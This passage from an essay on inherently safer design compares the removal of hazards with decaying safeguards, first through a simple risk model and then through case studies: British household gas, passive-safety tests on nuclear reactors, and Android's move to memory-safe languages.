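A small model shows how much this could matter and which quantities determine the result of the comparison. Its numbers are invented, so it can't estimate the danger in any real plant. Marais declines to put figures on organisational causes of risk, and warns of "qualitative guesses masquerading as quantitative values".

Suppose a hazard produces a dangerous event 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. Two independent safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, and an accident happens only if both fail:

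0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 accidents a year

If people keep both safeguards as good as new, the expected number of accidents at the plant over 20 years is 0.0002. Suppose instead that each safeguard's probability of failure doubles every five years.

| Year | Chance that each safeguard fails | Accidents a year | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.00004 | 4 times |
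| 10 | 0.04 | 0.00016 | 16 times |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.00064 | 64 times |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.00256 | 256 times |

Each safeguard is 16 times worse after 20 years, and because the two probabilities multiply, the accident rate is 16 × 16 = 256 times higher. The expected number of accidents over the whole period is the area under this curve:

∫ 0.00001 × 2^(2t/5) dt, from t = 0 to t = 20, ≈ 0.009

That is about 46 times the figure for well-kept safeguards. Three quarters of the total comes from the last five years. The first ten years contribute only about 0.0005, so a manager who reviewed the safeguards' record at the halfway point would have almost no evidence to judge them by.

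Now suppose the designers remove the hazard, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that some change brings it back. Nobody expects it, so it has no safeguards and every dangerous event becomes an accident. If nobody notices, the hazard stays until the end of the 20 years, which is ten years on average:

20 × 0.001 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.02 expected accidents

Removal does about twice as badly as the decaying safeguards. This calculation is a little unfair to removal, because it assumes that nobody investigates even after an accident. If the first accident leads people to remove the hazard again, the figure for removal falls to about 0.011, which is still worse than the safeguards' 0.009.

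Yearly inspection changes the result. If an inspector always finds a returned hazard and has it removed, it lasts half a year on average:

20 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001 expected accidents

| Policy | Expected accidents in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Two safeguards, kept as good as new | 0.0002 |
| Hazard removed, yearly inspection for its return | 0.001 |
| Two safeguards, each twice as likely to fail every five years | 0.009 |
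| Hazard removed, nobody looks for its return | 0.02 |

The two perfectly maintained safeguards in the top row do five times better than removal with yearly inspection, because they stop all but one in 10,000 dangerous events, while nothing guards against a removed hazard that returns. The top row is also the hardest to achieve. It requires 20 years of faultless upkeep on two devices, whereas the row below it requires one visit a year by someone who knows what to look for.

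The figure of 0.1 dangerous events a year appears in every calculation, so it has no effect on the ranking. For a system with a given life and given safeguards, the case for removal depends on how fast the safeguards decay, how often hazards return, and how soon people see a return. Changing any one of these can change the answer:

- If the failure probabilities double every ten years instead of every five, the decaying safeguards lead to about 0.001 expected accidents, the same as removal with yearly inspection.
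- If the chance of a return is below about 1 in 2,200 a year, removal beats the decaying safeguards even when nobody looks.
- A single inspection in year 10 halves the cost of unnoticed returns, from 0.02 to 0.01, and brings removal roughly level with the decaying safeguards.

The value of removal also depends on how long the system runs. Over ten years, removal with yearly inspection does about as well as the decaying safeguards, at 0.0005 each. Removal becomes the better option in the second decade, so it is worth more in a refinery that may run for fifty years than in a pilot plant due for demolition.

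The model probably overstates the risk left after removal, because it includes no protection against a hazard that returns. An office without gas still has smoke detectors and sprinklers for ordinary fires. If these prevented nine accidents in ten, unnoticed returns would cause 0.002 accidents instead of 0.02. Designers who remove a hazard therefore have a reason to keep any cheap, general safeguards that would still work if the hazard returned.

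### When safeguards fail together

The model overstates the safeguards' reliability because it assumes that they fail independently. In Marais's own example, the shut-off valve and the evacuation alarm both depend on the leak sensors. If a sensor fails, the gas keeps flowing and the occupants get no warning to leave.

Reliability engineers often describe such links with a *beta factor*, the fraction of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If that fraction is 10 per cent, the shared cause disables both safeguards with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Separate failures coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The chance that both fail is then about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 it would be if the safeguards failed independently.

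| Two safeguards over 20 years | Independent failures | 10 per cent from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as good as new | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Each twice as likely to fail every five years | 0.009 | 0.018 |

This reverses the awkward result above. Removal with yearly inspection, at 0.001, now does better than two safeguards in perfect condition. The two options are equal at a share of about 4 per cent. Few plant operators could promise a lower share if the same crew maintains both devices from the same budget.

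Correlation also makes the safeguards' decline harder to see. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the accident rate rises by a factor of about 34 over the 20 years, compared with 256 for independent safeguards. The rise is smaller because the system starts with a much higher accident rate, but someone who watched only the trend would think the correlated safeguards were ageing better.

Marais assumes independence in her equations and leaves dependencies for future work. The effect of that assumption varies with the question. To find the chance that a single measure fails through any one of several flaws, she uses a formula that, in its simplest case, is

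p(measure fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the probability of one flaw. If the flaws tend to occur together, this formula overstates the danger. Twelve flaws with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each give about 1.2 per cent if they are independent, but only 0.1 per cent if they always coincide, since one bad day then accounts for all of them. With layered safeguards, as at Bhopal, the same assumption understates it.

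The model also treats the return of a removed hazard and the yearly inspection as unrelated, but a company that lets builders reroute a gas line without review may well have stopped inspecting too. In that company, the expected number of accidents rises from 0.001 towards 0.02. Removal still leaves fewer things that have to go right, but it can't protect a company that has stopped inspecting altogether.

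### Is the argument true by definition?

A sceptic might say that the argument proves nothing, because permanence is part of the definition of inherently safer design. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, in a definition that both Contra Costa Health and the National Academies quote, calls a process inherently safer only if the reduction or elimination of its hazards is "permanent and inseparable". In testimony to the US Senate, Hendershot (2006) took a similar phrase from a dictionary to explain the word "inherent". When a hazard returns, a defender can always reply that the design was never inherently safer, so no evidence could count against the claim that inherently safer designs don't decay.

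The objection holds against anyone who argues that way, and against part of Marais's scheme, since she calls elimination fully effective "by definition". But elimination here means only that the named hazard is absent now. Whether it will still be absent in twenty years depends on refurbishments, suppliers and tenants, not on the definition. Removal came last in one version of the model, which could not have happened if the argument were true by definition.

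"Permanent" works better as a design aim than as a prediction. Contra Costa Health quotes the definition and still makes operators look again at each major change. "Inseparable" is the more useful half of the phrase because it suggests testing how much work it would take to undo the change. A building without gas pipes can't have a gas leak until someone installs pipes, but a plant that has emptied its chlorine tank and left it connected could have a chlorine leak after a single delivery. Both have eliminated the hazard today, but the yearly chance of its return should be estimated much higher for the plant.

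### Does a smaller hazard do just as well?

Someone could accept all this and still doubt that removing a hazard is better than reducing it. A small tank stays small, just as a pipe that was never installed can't corrode, so the safety gained by reducing a hazard might last as well as the safety gained by eliminating it. ISO's definition of inherently safe design gives this objection some support, since it covers both reduction and elimination.

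A reduction in the hazard may last, but the remaining hazard still needs safeguards, and these deteriorate. Suppose the designers in the model cut dangerous events from 0.1 to 0.01 a year and keep the same two independent safeguards, which deteriorate as before. Every accident rate in the table falls by a factor of ten. Over 20 years the plant can expect about 0.0009 accidents, which is as good as removing the hazard and inspecting yearly. But the rate still rises by a factor of 256, and after 30 years the expected total is 0.015 accidents, compared with 0.0015 for removal.

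Reducing the hazard therefore gains time, which may be all that a system with a short life needs. It can also lessen the need for safeguards. In *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*, a paper on a project for the British safety regulator, Mansfield and Cassidy argue that a less hazardous plant relies less on added safety systems and management controls, which "can and do fail". In the extreme, they say, the danger may be so low that the plant doesn't need many of these controls. At that point, which was Kletz's target, the decay of safeguards no longer matters, and it makes little practical difference whether the hazard was reduced or eliminated.

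Many reductions are also less durable than they look. Someone repairing leak-resistant tubing may replace it with ordinary tubing. Keeping a large tank a quarter full reduces the hazard only as long as staff stick to that limit, so using a tank a quarter of the size is more reliable. Mansfield and Cassidy's examples of milder conditions include storage at low temperature, which in a warm climate depends on refrigeration that somebody can switch off, as happened at Bhopal.

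## What happened in practice where a hazard was removed?

Records from household gas in Britain, tests on nuclear reactors and the Android operating system show what happened when a hazard was removed from a real system. A model with invented numbers can show only which quantities decide the comparison. The British gas supply has been free of its hazard the longest. It is an unusual case because the people who removed the hazard were not trying to make anything safer.

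### Carbon monoxide in British household gas

For most of the twentieth century, British homes burned gas made from coal, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. From the late 1950s, mainly for economic reasons, the gas industry turned to cheaper ways of making gas, and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. By the mid-1970s, the carbon monoxide hazard had almost gone from the public supply.

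Researchers have used national suicide figures to measure the effect, because household gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides there fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, when household gas accounted for almost none. In most other European countries, suicides kept rising over the same years.

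Gas accounted for about 2,290 of the 5,714 suicides, or 40 per cent. The total fell by 2,021, whereas it would hardly have changed if other means had simply replaced gas. Suicides by all other means therefore rose by only about 270, or 8 per cent, and a growing population would account for part of that.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, examined the years 1960 to 1971 in more detail. Suicides from household gas fell markedly in every age group of both sexes, in Scotland as well as in England and Wales, and the timing matched the fall in the gas supply's carbon monoxide content. Kreitman considered whether a new international classification of causes of death could explain the figures, but concluded that the fall in carbon monoxide was probably the reason. Better psychiatric services and the work of voluntary agencies could not have produced this pattern, because both would presumably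 have reduced suicides by other methods too, and those generally rose.

That rise is the main difficulty with the case, because some of the people who would have died from gas may have died by other means. Kreitman found a "compensatory" trend in certain groups. The systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* gives the following ratios of suicide rates after the change to rates before it, where 1 means no change.

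| | Household gas | All other means |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 0.07 | 1.28 |
| Scotland | 0.10 | 1.57 |
| Northern Ireland | 0.19 | 1.24 (could be chance) |

The ratio of 1.28 implies a larger rise than the death counts do, presumably because it covers different years. The results in Scotland were less favourable. According to *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, Scotland's rate of suicide from household gas fell by 4.0 per 100,000 between 1962 and 1975, but its overall suicide rate fell by only 0.9. A rise in suicides by other methods offset about three quarters of the reduction.

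In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew looked at Scotland and the Netherlands, where the gas change seemed to have had less effect. They concluded that a coincidental rise in other suicides had hidden the benefit. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (1984), offer a possible reason for such a rise. Between 1962 and 1971, unemployment in the United Kingdom rose while the suicide rate fell, contrary to earlier British experience. When they left out deaths from household gas, unemployment and suicide moved together again, with a correlation of +0.88 between 1955 and 1980. This doesn't prove that unemployment was responsible, because any two series that rise over the same decades will correlate, but it does make displacement to other methods a less obvious explanation.

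*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of systematic reviews, has usable figures for 13 countries. Suicides from household gas fell in all 13, while suicides by other means rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three.

For England and Wales, the conclusion holds even if the gas change caused the entire rise in other suicides. By the ratios in the table, the total would then be 0.4 × 0.07 + 0.6 × 1.28, or about 0.80 of its earlier level, a fall of a fifth. In Scotland, the same pessimistic assumption gives a fall of about a tenth.

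The overall suicide rate did not keep falling. *Suicide epidemics*, a study of trends over time, reports that the male rate in England and Wales rose from 12.4 per 100,000 in 1975 to 15.2 in 1992. But the public gas supply was still free of carbon monoxide, and putting carbon monoxide back would have meant rebuilding the gasworks and converting the nation's cookers and boilers again. Natural gas can still explode, and a faulty boiler can still produce carbon monoxide, so homes with gas still need safeguards against both.

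### A reactor that shut itself down

In an emergency, a nuclear reactor's operators have to stop the chain reaction and then keep cooling the core, because the radioactive products of fission continue to give off heat. Most plants do both with active safeguards, which can fail. They stop the reaction with a *scram*, the rapid insertion of rods that absorb neutrons, and remove the heat with powered pumps.

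On 3 April 1986, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States tested whether a reactor would shut itself down when its cooling was interrupted. Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small reactor cooled by liquid sodium, with a design power of 62.5 megawatts of heat. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two tests from full power. In one, the engineers stopped the flow of sodium that carried heat away to the steam plant. In the other, they bypassed the emergency shutdown, or scram, that would normally respond, and turned off the pumps that pushed sodium through the core. The reactor shut itself down both times, without a scram or any action by the operators.

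The reactor's chain reaction faded mainly because materials expand when they get hot. When the reactor could no longer send heat to the steam plant, the sodium coolant returning to the core became warmer. This made the structure supporting the fuel expand, so more neutrons escaped without splitting an atom.

The fading has an obstacle to overcome. Physicists call the tendency of a chain reaction to grow or die away its *reactivity*, and a reactor gains reactivity as its fuel cools. A reactor that is shutting itself down therefore works against its own progress. In EBR-II, going from full power to zero released 0.30 "dollars" of reactivity (the dollar is a standard unit), while each degree Fahrenheit of warming at the core inlet removed 0.004. The warming needed was therefore

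0.30 / 0.004 = 75°F, or about 42°C

(The paper also gives the second figure as 0.0022 per degree Celsius, which looks like a conversion error. It should be about 0.0072.) The temperature of the sodium leaving the core fell from the start and never rose above its full-power level.

Losing the pumps was the more severe test. The flow dropped faster than the power, so the sodium in the core heated up quickly before expansion brought the power down and natural circulation took over the cooling. The engineers predicted that the hottest fuel cladding, the steel tube around the fuel, would reach at most 672°C if the pumps took 300 seconds to run down, and at most 802°C if they took about 95 seconds, which simulated a complete power cut.

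That second prediction was above the usual limit of 715°C for events that operators expect occasionally. Before the test, the team heated fuel samples in a furnace and ran an assembly hot inside the reactor until its cladding failed, to learn how long the fuel could withstand higher temperatures. In the test, the measured sodium temperatures agreed well with the predictions, and neither the core nor the plant was damaged.

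The result depends on the fuel. EBR-II used a uranium alloy, which conducts heat well, so the inside of the fuel stays fairly close to the sodium's temperature and adds little reactivity when it cools. Uranium oxide conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter inside, so Planchon and colleagues expected an oxide core to respond much less favourably to both accidents.

Refuelling could therefore bring the hazard back. According to Sackett's *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype* (1997), EBR-II ran for 30 years and tested virtually every type of fast reactor fuel. Before each set of tests in the 1986 programme, the engineers repeated their calculations for the fuel then in the core. They also found that they could check the shutdown property without staging an emergency, by raising and lowering the coolant flow by 30 per cent and watching how the power followed. Planchon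 and colleagues report that such small tests were highly reliable guides to what happened at full power. In Marais's terms, this makes the shutdown property observable.

Other hazards remained. A motor that pulled out a control rod at the wrong moment could easily have overpowered the effect of expansion, so the engineers eliminated that hazard for the duration of the test by disconnecting the motors. The motors can't stay disconnected in an operating reactor, because its operators need to move the rods.

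The engineers also kept a special high-temperature scram in reserve during the pump tests, which would have been necessary if the pumps had stopped abruptly at high power. Safety therefore depended partly on the pumps slowing down gradually. The team had rebuilt the pump controls to make them do so, but a seized pump would still stop abruptly.

### Cooling a commercial reactor without power

The HTR-PM reactor in Shandong, China, addresses the heat that remains after the chain reaction stops. Helium cools the reactor, and its fuel consists of balls 60 millimetres across, each holding thousands of coated grains of uranium. The coatings keep the radioactive material in as long as the fuel stays below about 1,620°C.

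The designers kept the core below that temperature by spreading the fuel thinly. According to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, the core produces about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth as much as an ordinary commercial reactor. Each cubic metre produces so little heat that conduction, radiation and natural convection can carry it out through the vessel wall.

The operators tested the plant's two reactors on 13 August and 1 September 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation*. They cut the power to the helium circulator and the feedwater pumps while each reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat. In *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*, Duckett reports that the temperature rose to about 900°C, then fell and levelled off over the 50 hours of monitoring. The peak left a margin of about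 700°C.

The tests did not show that the reactor could also stop its own chain reaction. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, points out in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* that cutting the power triggered a scram, which inserted the shutdown rods as usual.

Japan's nuclear research agency, JAEA, ran a safety test on a smaller research reactor of a related type. The operators started at full power, stopped all the helium circulators and kept the control rods out (*Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State*, 2025). As the core got hotter it became less reactive, and after fifteen minutes the power was close to zero. The fuel stayed below its design limit of 1,600°C.

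About fourteen hours later the power rose again, because the core had cooled and contained less xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. The power then settled at about 1.2 per cent. The reactor could run safely at that level, but it had not shut down, and somebody would eventually have to insert the rods.

### Inherent, passive or just "safe"

All of these reactors still contain the most basic nuclear hazard, a large quantity of radioactive material. Their designers removed a narrower hazard, the possibility that the core overheats when particular equipment fails. Whether even that counts as elimination depends on what keeps the core cool.

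The HTR-PM's low power density is an inherent feature, which can't fail while the fuel and the layout stay the same. But the heat that leaves the vessel goes to a passive cavity cooling system, which has parts that could block, leak or corrode. The tests took place just before the plant began commercial operation, so they can't show how the cooling system will perform after thirty years.

GRS objects to calling the HTR-PM "inherently safe", and prefers to call it a reactor with "inherently safe characteristics". It cites advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency in the early 1990s against using the label without qualification for a whole reactor or plant. The point is more than pedantic, because the HTR-PM has hazards that an ordinary reactor either lacks or handles differently:

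- Air entering the core could attack the hot graphite. GRS considers serious early entry unlikely, since it would take two leaks at once to create a draught like a chimney's.
- The water in the steam generator is at a higher pressure than the helium, so a leak would push water or steam towards the core. This would increase the reactivity and oxidise the graphite. The designers placed the steam generator lower than the reactor and provided ways to isolate it and release the pressure.
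- The building is not pressure-tight. Early in an accident, the coatings on the fuel grains have to hold the radioactive material.

Valves that isolate a steam generator are ordinary safeguards and need the same testing as any others. Planchon and colleagues at one point call reactors like theirs "extraordinarily and inherently safe", but their conclusion says that such a plant can be inherently safe "for severe undercooling accidents". Their tests support only the narrower claim.

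### Memory errors in Android

Programs written in C or C++ can write past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data, or keep using memory after releasing it. An attacker who finds one of these mistakes can sometimes take control of the device. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of these mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects many of them, and run-time checks stop the program when others occur.

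Google had spent years on safeguards before it changed languages. Engineers patched flaws as people reported them, added defences that made flaws harder to exploit, and ran *fuzzers*, tools that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*|Google (2024)

, the company describes these measures as a recurring cost that needs constant pressure to keep up.

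Around 2019, the Android team began writing new code in memory-safe languages. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. Their share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

The share of memory errors can fall simply because other flaws become more common, so the counts matter more. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory errors in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. In September 2024, Google projected 36 for that year. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114 a year. Memory-safe languages don't prevent flaws such as a badly designed password check. The total still fell because memory errors dropped by more, and Google considers these errors more severe than most other flaws and more likely to attract attackers.

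### Why changing only the new code works

Google did not rewrite Android. Most of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, which makes the size of the fall surprising.

The explanation is that flaws in old code become rarer, because people find and fix them. If flaws last L years on average and their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the density of flaws in code that is t years old is

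density = starting density × e^(−t/L)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, as Google assumes in its simulation, new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. If they last about 4 years, it has 3.4 times as many.

Suppose programmers add 100 memory errors a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average. The number of errors in the code settles at 100 × 2.5 = 250, when programmers fix old errors as fast as they add new ones. If they then stop adding errors, the number falls to 250 × e^(−2), or about 34, after five years, even if they change old code only to fix errors.

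Programmers change languages gradually. Google simulated a ten-year transition in a codebase that doubles every six years, and the number of memory errors fell even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing. The real figures followed the simulation fairly well, apart from a slight rise in 2023, when Google received an unusually large number of reports.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) provides independent evidence for the decay. It examined 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects and found an average lifetime of about 4 years, with a roughly exponential distribution. The average ranged from about 2 years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to about 7 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. With a 7-year average lifetime, five-year-old code still has about half as many flaws per line as new code, so a project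 like OpenSSL would have to wait much longer for the same benefit.

These lifetimes come only from flaws that somebody eventually found. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its models had found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old, and one that was 27. A few flaws that old are consistent with an exponential distribution, since with an average lifetime of 4 years, about 7 flaws in 1,000 last for twenty. But if a better search would find many more, old code is less safe than this distribution implies.

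### Risk that falls with age

The Android evidence counts against any general rule that risk rises as a system gets older. Unlike a repaired valve, which starts to wear again, a corrected line of code stays correct until somebody edits it. Software repairs therefore accumulate, and the danger comes mostly from new work. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Google as saying the problem is "overwhelmingly with new code".

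This fits the earlier account's claim that changes add risk, as they did at Bhopal, but contradicts its claim that age does too. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a memory error in Linux that one programmer introduced in 2015 and another removed about a year later while tidying the code, without marking it as a security problem. Six months after that, someone adding a new feature put it back. But age alone does not make software deteriorate as it does a valve or a gas sensor.

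The improvement still depends on upkeep. If people stopped looking for flaws in old code, the flaws would remain, and the drop in reports would look like progress. Alexopoulos and colleagues warn that a fall in discoveries can reflect less searching. A phone that no longer receives updates also keeps every flaw that remained after its last one.

### Code marked "unsafe"

Rust programmers sometimes need to control hardware directly or call code written in C. They can put such code in a block marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows some operations that it would otherwise reject. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in these blocks.

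In 2025 Google found a memory error in CrabbyAVIF, an Android component written in Rust, shortly before it would have reached the public. The code could write past the end of its reserved memory. According to Vander Stoep, an older safeguard in Android's memory allocator would have prevented anyone from exploiting the error. The allocator places protected areas around large blocks of memory, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silent corruption. Many Android devices use this allocator, but Google has not yet made it mandatory.

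One flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust is a density of 0.2 per million. Vander Stoep puts the historical density for Android's C and C++ code at about 1,000 per million, and claims a reduction of more than a thousandfold. An estimate from a single flaw is uncertain. The usual statistical range for a count of one extends to between five and six, and at the top of that range the Rust density would still be about 900 times lower. People have also had less time to search the newer Rust code. If they had also found only half its flaws so far, the factor would be about 450.

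The unsafe blocks also had fewer memory errors than the same amount of C or C++ would. They make up 4 per cent of the 5 million lines, or 200,000 lines, which would contain about 200 memory errors at the density of C and C++. Vander Stoep suggests that this is because the blocks get closer review and Rust keeps most of its checks on inside them. The marking helps too, since a reviewer can search for "unsafe" and find every place where the hazard might have returned.

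Google is reporting on its own product, and it credits some of the overall fall to better protection of the remaining C and C++ code. The comparison between languages is stronger evidence than the overall fall, because many of the same engineers write both and follow the same review process. Programmers may still choose Rust for tasks that are easier to make safe, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference of several hundred times.

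### What three chosen successes can establish

These cases are well known because removal worked, so they are not a random sample. If a removed hazard came back and killed someone, the death might be recorded as an ordinary accident. The cases can show that removal is possible in very different kinds of system and that its effect can be large, but not how often it succeeds.

These cases also give little evidence of how often hazards return, which the numerical model depended on. The British gas supply has gone about fifty years without carbon monoxide coming back, but even with a 6 per cent chance of return each year, a run of fifty clear years would happen about one time in twenty. In the model, removal without inspection needed a chance as low as 1 in 2,200 a year, and no single system could run long enough to confirm that.

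None of the three cases shows how removing the hazard compares with the best alternative use of the money. No British region kept coal gas and spent the savings on safeguards, and nobody ran a second EBR-II with oxide fuel and highly reliable pumps. Android comes closest, since the same product contains both Rust code and C and C++ code with layers of safeguards, but the Android data count flaws rather than successful attacks.

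The gas and Android cases suggest why some removals last. Gas companies had no reason to return to coal gas, which cost more to make. Android programmers who write in Rust get the memory checks even when they aren't thinking about security, and Vander Stoep reports that their code changes spend about 25 per cent less time in review. In both cases the safer option was also cheaper or easier, so the pressure to save money and effort, which weakens safeguards, helped keep the hazard away.

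## When can a hazard be removed at the design stage?

A cooker needs a gas that burns, but it doesn't need carbon monoxide, so the British gas industry could take the poison out of the supply and still sell people a way to cook. Many hazards are harder to separate from the system that contains them. Designers can usually remove one only if five conditions hold:

1. The system can do its job without the hazard.
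2. The designers know about the hazard while they can still change the design.
3. A workable alternative exists.
4. The designers control the part of the system where the hazard arises.
5. People can check that the hazard is gone, and nobody can easily bring it back.

### Hazards that come with the job

The space shuttle could not do its job without getting very hot. A spacecraft in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second, so the kinetic energy of each kilogram is

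½ × 7,800² ≈ 30 million joules

In orbit, each kilogram of the space shuttle had about seven times as much kinetic energy as a kilogram of TNT releases. To land, the shuttle had to lose nearly all of that energy, so it braked against the air, which turned the energy into heat.

Rockets could in principle do the braking instead. The exhaust from the shuttle's main engines left at about 4.4 kilometres a second. With engines like these, the ratio of the vehicle's mass before braking to its mass afterwards would be at least

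e^(7.8/4.4) ≈ 5.9

Each tonne that landed would need almost five tonnes of propellant already in orbit. The shuttle weighed roughly 100 tonnes on landing, so it would have needed nearly 500 tonnes of propellant, but it could carry less than 30 tonnes of cargo.

In her partial risk analysis of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up during re-entry in 2003, Marais accepts the heat of re-entry and turns to a stronger structure, inspection and escape. These measures make it less likely that hot gas gets into the wing, or that the crew die if it does.

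Unlike the heat of re-entry, the falling foam that struck Columbia's wing during launch was not something a spacecraft's job requires, so it could in principle be removed by design. After the accident, NASA removed the foam ramp that had broken off the fuel tank and fitted electric heaters to stop ice forming in its place. This eliminated one source of debris, but on the next flight, in 2005, a large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank.

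Oil and gas companies have the same difficulty as the shuttle's designers, because the hazard is what they produce. In *Inherent Safety*, Edwards, Foster and colleagues (2015) describe how they apply inherently safer design at Granherne, an oil and gas design consultancy. They concede that eliminating the gas "might mean that we do not produce a field at all". Reducing the quantity has limits too. Dalzell and Willing, in *Safer Design*, point out that less than 500 kilograms of hydrocarbons can cause a major explosion, so an offshore platform is unlikely to meet Kletz's target of holding so little that a leak hardly matters.

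Edwards and colleagues conclude that designers who can't eliminate a hazard should separate people from it. They cite Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that burned in 1988, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. The living quarters stood on top of the production equipment. Edwards and colleagues argue that most of the victims would have lived if the quarters had been on a second platform, joined to the first by a bridge.

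Some writers count separation as a principle of inherently safer design. It is mitigation in the sense used here, as is moving a refinery's offices to a remote site. But it is unusually stable, because moving 200 beds back above the gas would take a deliberate decision, while a company under cost pressure can let an alarm decay without deciding to.

### Finding out too late

The severity of a hazard may also become clear only after the design is fixed. The shuttle had been flying for more than twenty years with its wings beside a foam-covered tank when the loss of Columbia showed how much damage the foam could do. By then, moving the crew's vehicle out of the path of the foam would have meant designing a new spacecraft.

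In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. Once the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Process engineers face a smaller version of the dilemma in every project. They choose the chemistry first, then the main equipment and the layout, then the details of pipes and instruments, and each choice limits the next. A safety specialist who joins when the details are ready has plenty of information but can change very little of the design.

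According to Dalzell and Willing, who worked for the oil company BP Amoco, the disasters at Flixborough and Piper Alpha led to laws requiring formal safety assessments. When companies across the industry first applied these assessments to new plants, specialists did the studies after most of the design was settled. They could recommend better fire protection but could do little to remove the source of the fire. Later regulations called for hazard analysis to inform the design. Even then, they write, most of the effort and money went into control and mitigation, because those benefits were easier to quantify.

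They also blame project schedules, which leave designers no time to think about alternatives at the very stage when alternatives are cheapest.

The dilemma is milder for familiar hazards, because designers can recognise them from very little information. Granherne holds its workshops on inherently safer design before formal, detailed hazard identification. The main documents that Edwards and colleagues ask for don't require a finished design: a layout, the expected number and location of people, flow diagrams, the properties of the materials, and a list of major equipment. Someone who knows that a plant will hold 40 tonnes of toxic liquid beside an office can already ask whether it needs to hold so much, or whether the office needs to be there.

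An early workshop helps much less with a hazard that nobody has imagined. If shuttle engineers in the 1970s had listed everything they considered dangerous, foam might well have been missing or low on the list.

### Does a late change really cost far more?

Advocates of early action usually argue for it with a curve of rising costs. Edwards and colleagues reproduce one of Kletz's favourite slides, which shows such a curve. A design change is cheap at the concept stage and becomes steadily more expensive, while the risk it can remove shrinks. They present the slide as an illustration, not a plot of measured costs.

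The best-known measurements of how correction costs grow during a project come from software. In the 1970s Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American company TRW, collected figures from several large firms on the cost of correcting errors at different stages. He concluded that on a large project, correcting an error in the requirements after delivery could cost about 100 times as much as correcting it at the start. The figure became a rule of thumb, but people often repeated it without saying that it applied to large projects. In 2001 Boehm and Victor Basili put the ratio closer to 5 for small, non-critical systems.

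In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (online 2016, journal 2017), Tim Menzies, William Nichols and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Fixing problems in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than fixing them soon after they were introduced. They suggest that the delay effect may be a relic of older ways of working that still appears in some kinds of project.

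This is strong evidence against a universal law but weaker evidence about any particular project. All the teams followed the same disciplined method, the Team Software Process, in which programmers record their time and defects and review their work closely. Such teams may keep their code easy to change late in a project. The study also measured programmers' effort, which excludes any harm a flaw does to users before someone fixes it.

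Physical plant probably does follow the rising curve, but for a different reason than Boehm's figures suggest. A programmer corrects the source code once and can then copy the correction at almost no cost. An engineer replacing a pipe has to stop the process, drain and purge the line, cut out the old metal, weld in the new and test it, then repeat all of this at the next plant. If the engineer wants a different reaction, the vessels, pumps and foundations may all be unsuitable.

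How steep the curve is determines how sure designers should be before they act. Suppose that removing a suspected hazard costs 1 unit now and k units later, and that the chance that it turns out to be a real problem is p. Removing it now costs 1. Waiting costs pk on average, because the designers pay only if the problem is real. Acting now is therefore cheaper when

p > 1/k

| Cost of a late change, compared with an early one | Act now if the chance of a real problem is above |
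|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 per cent |
| 10 times | 10 per cent |
| 5 times | 20 per cent |
| 1.2 times | 83 per cent |

Designers should remove a hazard even on slight suspicion if fixing it later would take much more effort, but they would do better to wait and see if delay adds little effort, as Menzies and colleagues found.

That comparison leaves out the harm from accidents. If a real hazard does an average of h units of harm before anyone removes it, the threshold falls to 1/(k + h). With k at 1.2 and h at 20, it drops from 83 per cent to about 5 per cent. So the argument for early removal holds even if the cost curve is flat, whenever the possible harm is large. Avoiding that harm is a stronger reason for early removal than the "100 times" figure some advocates rely on.

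### A workable alternative, in the right hands

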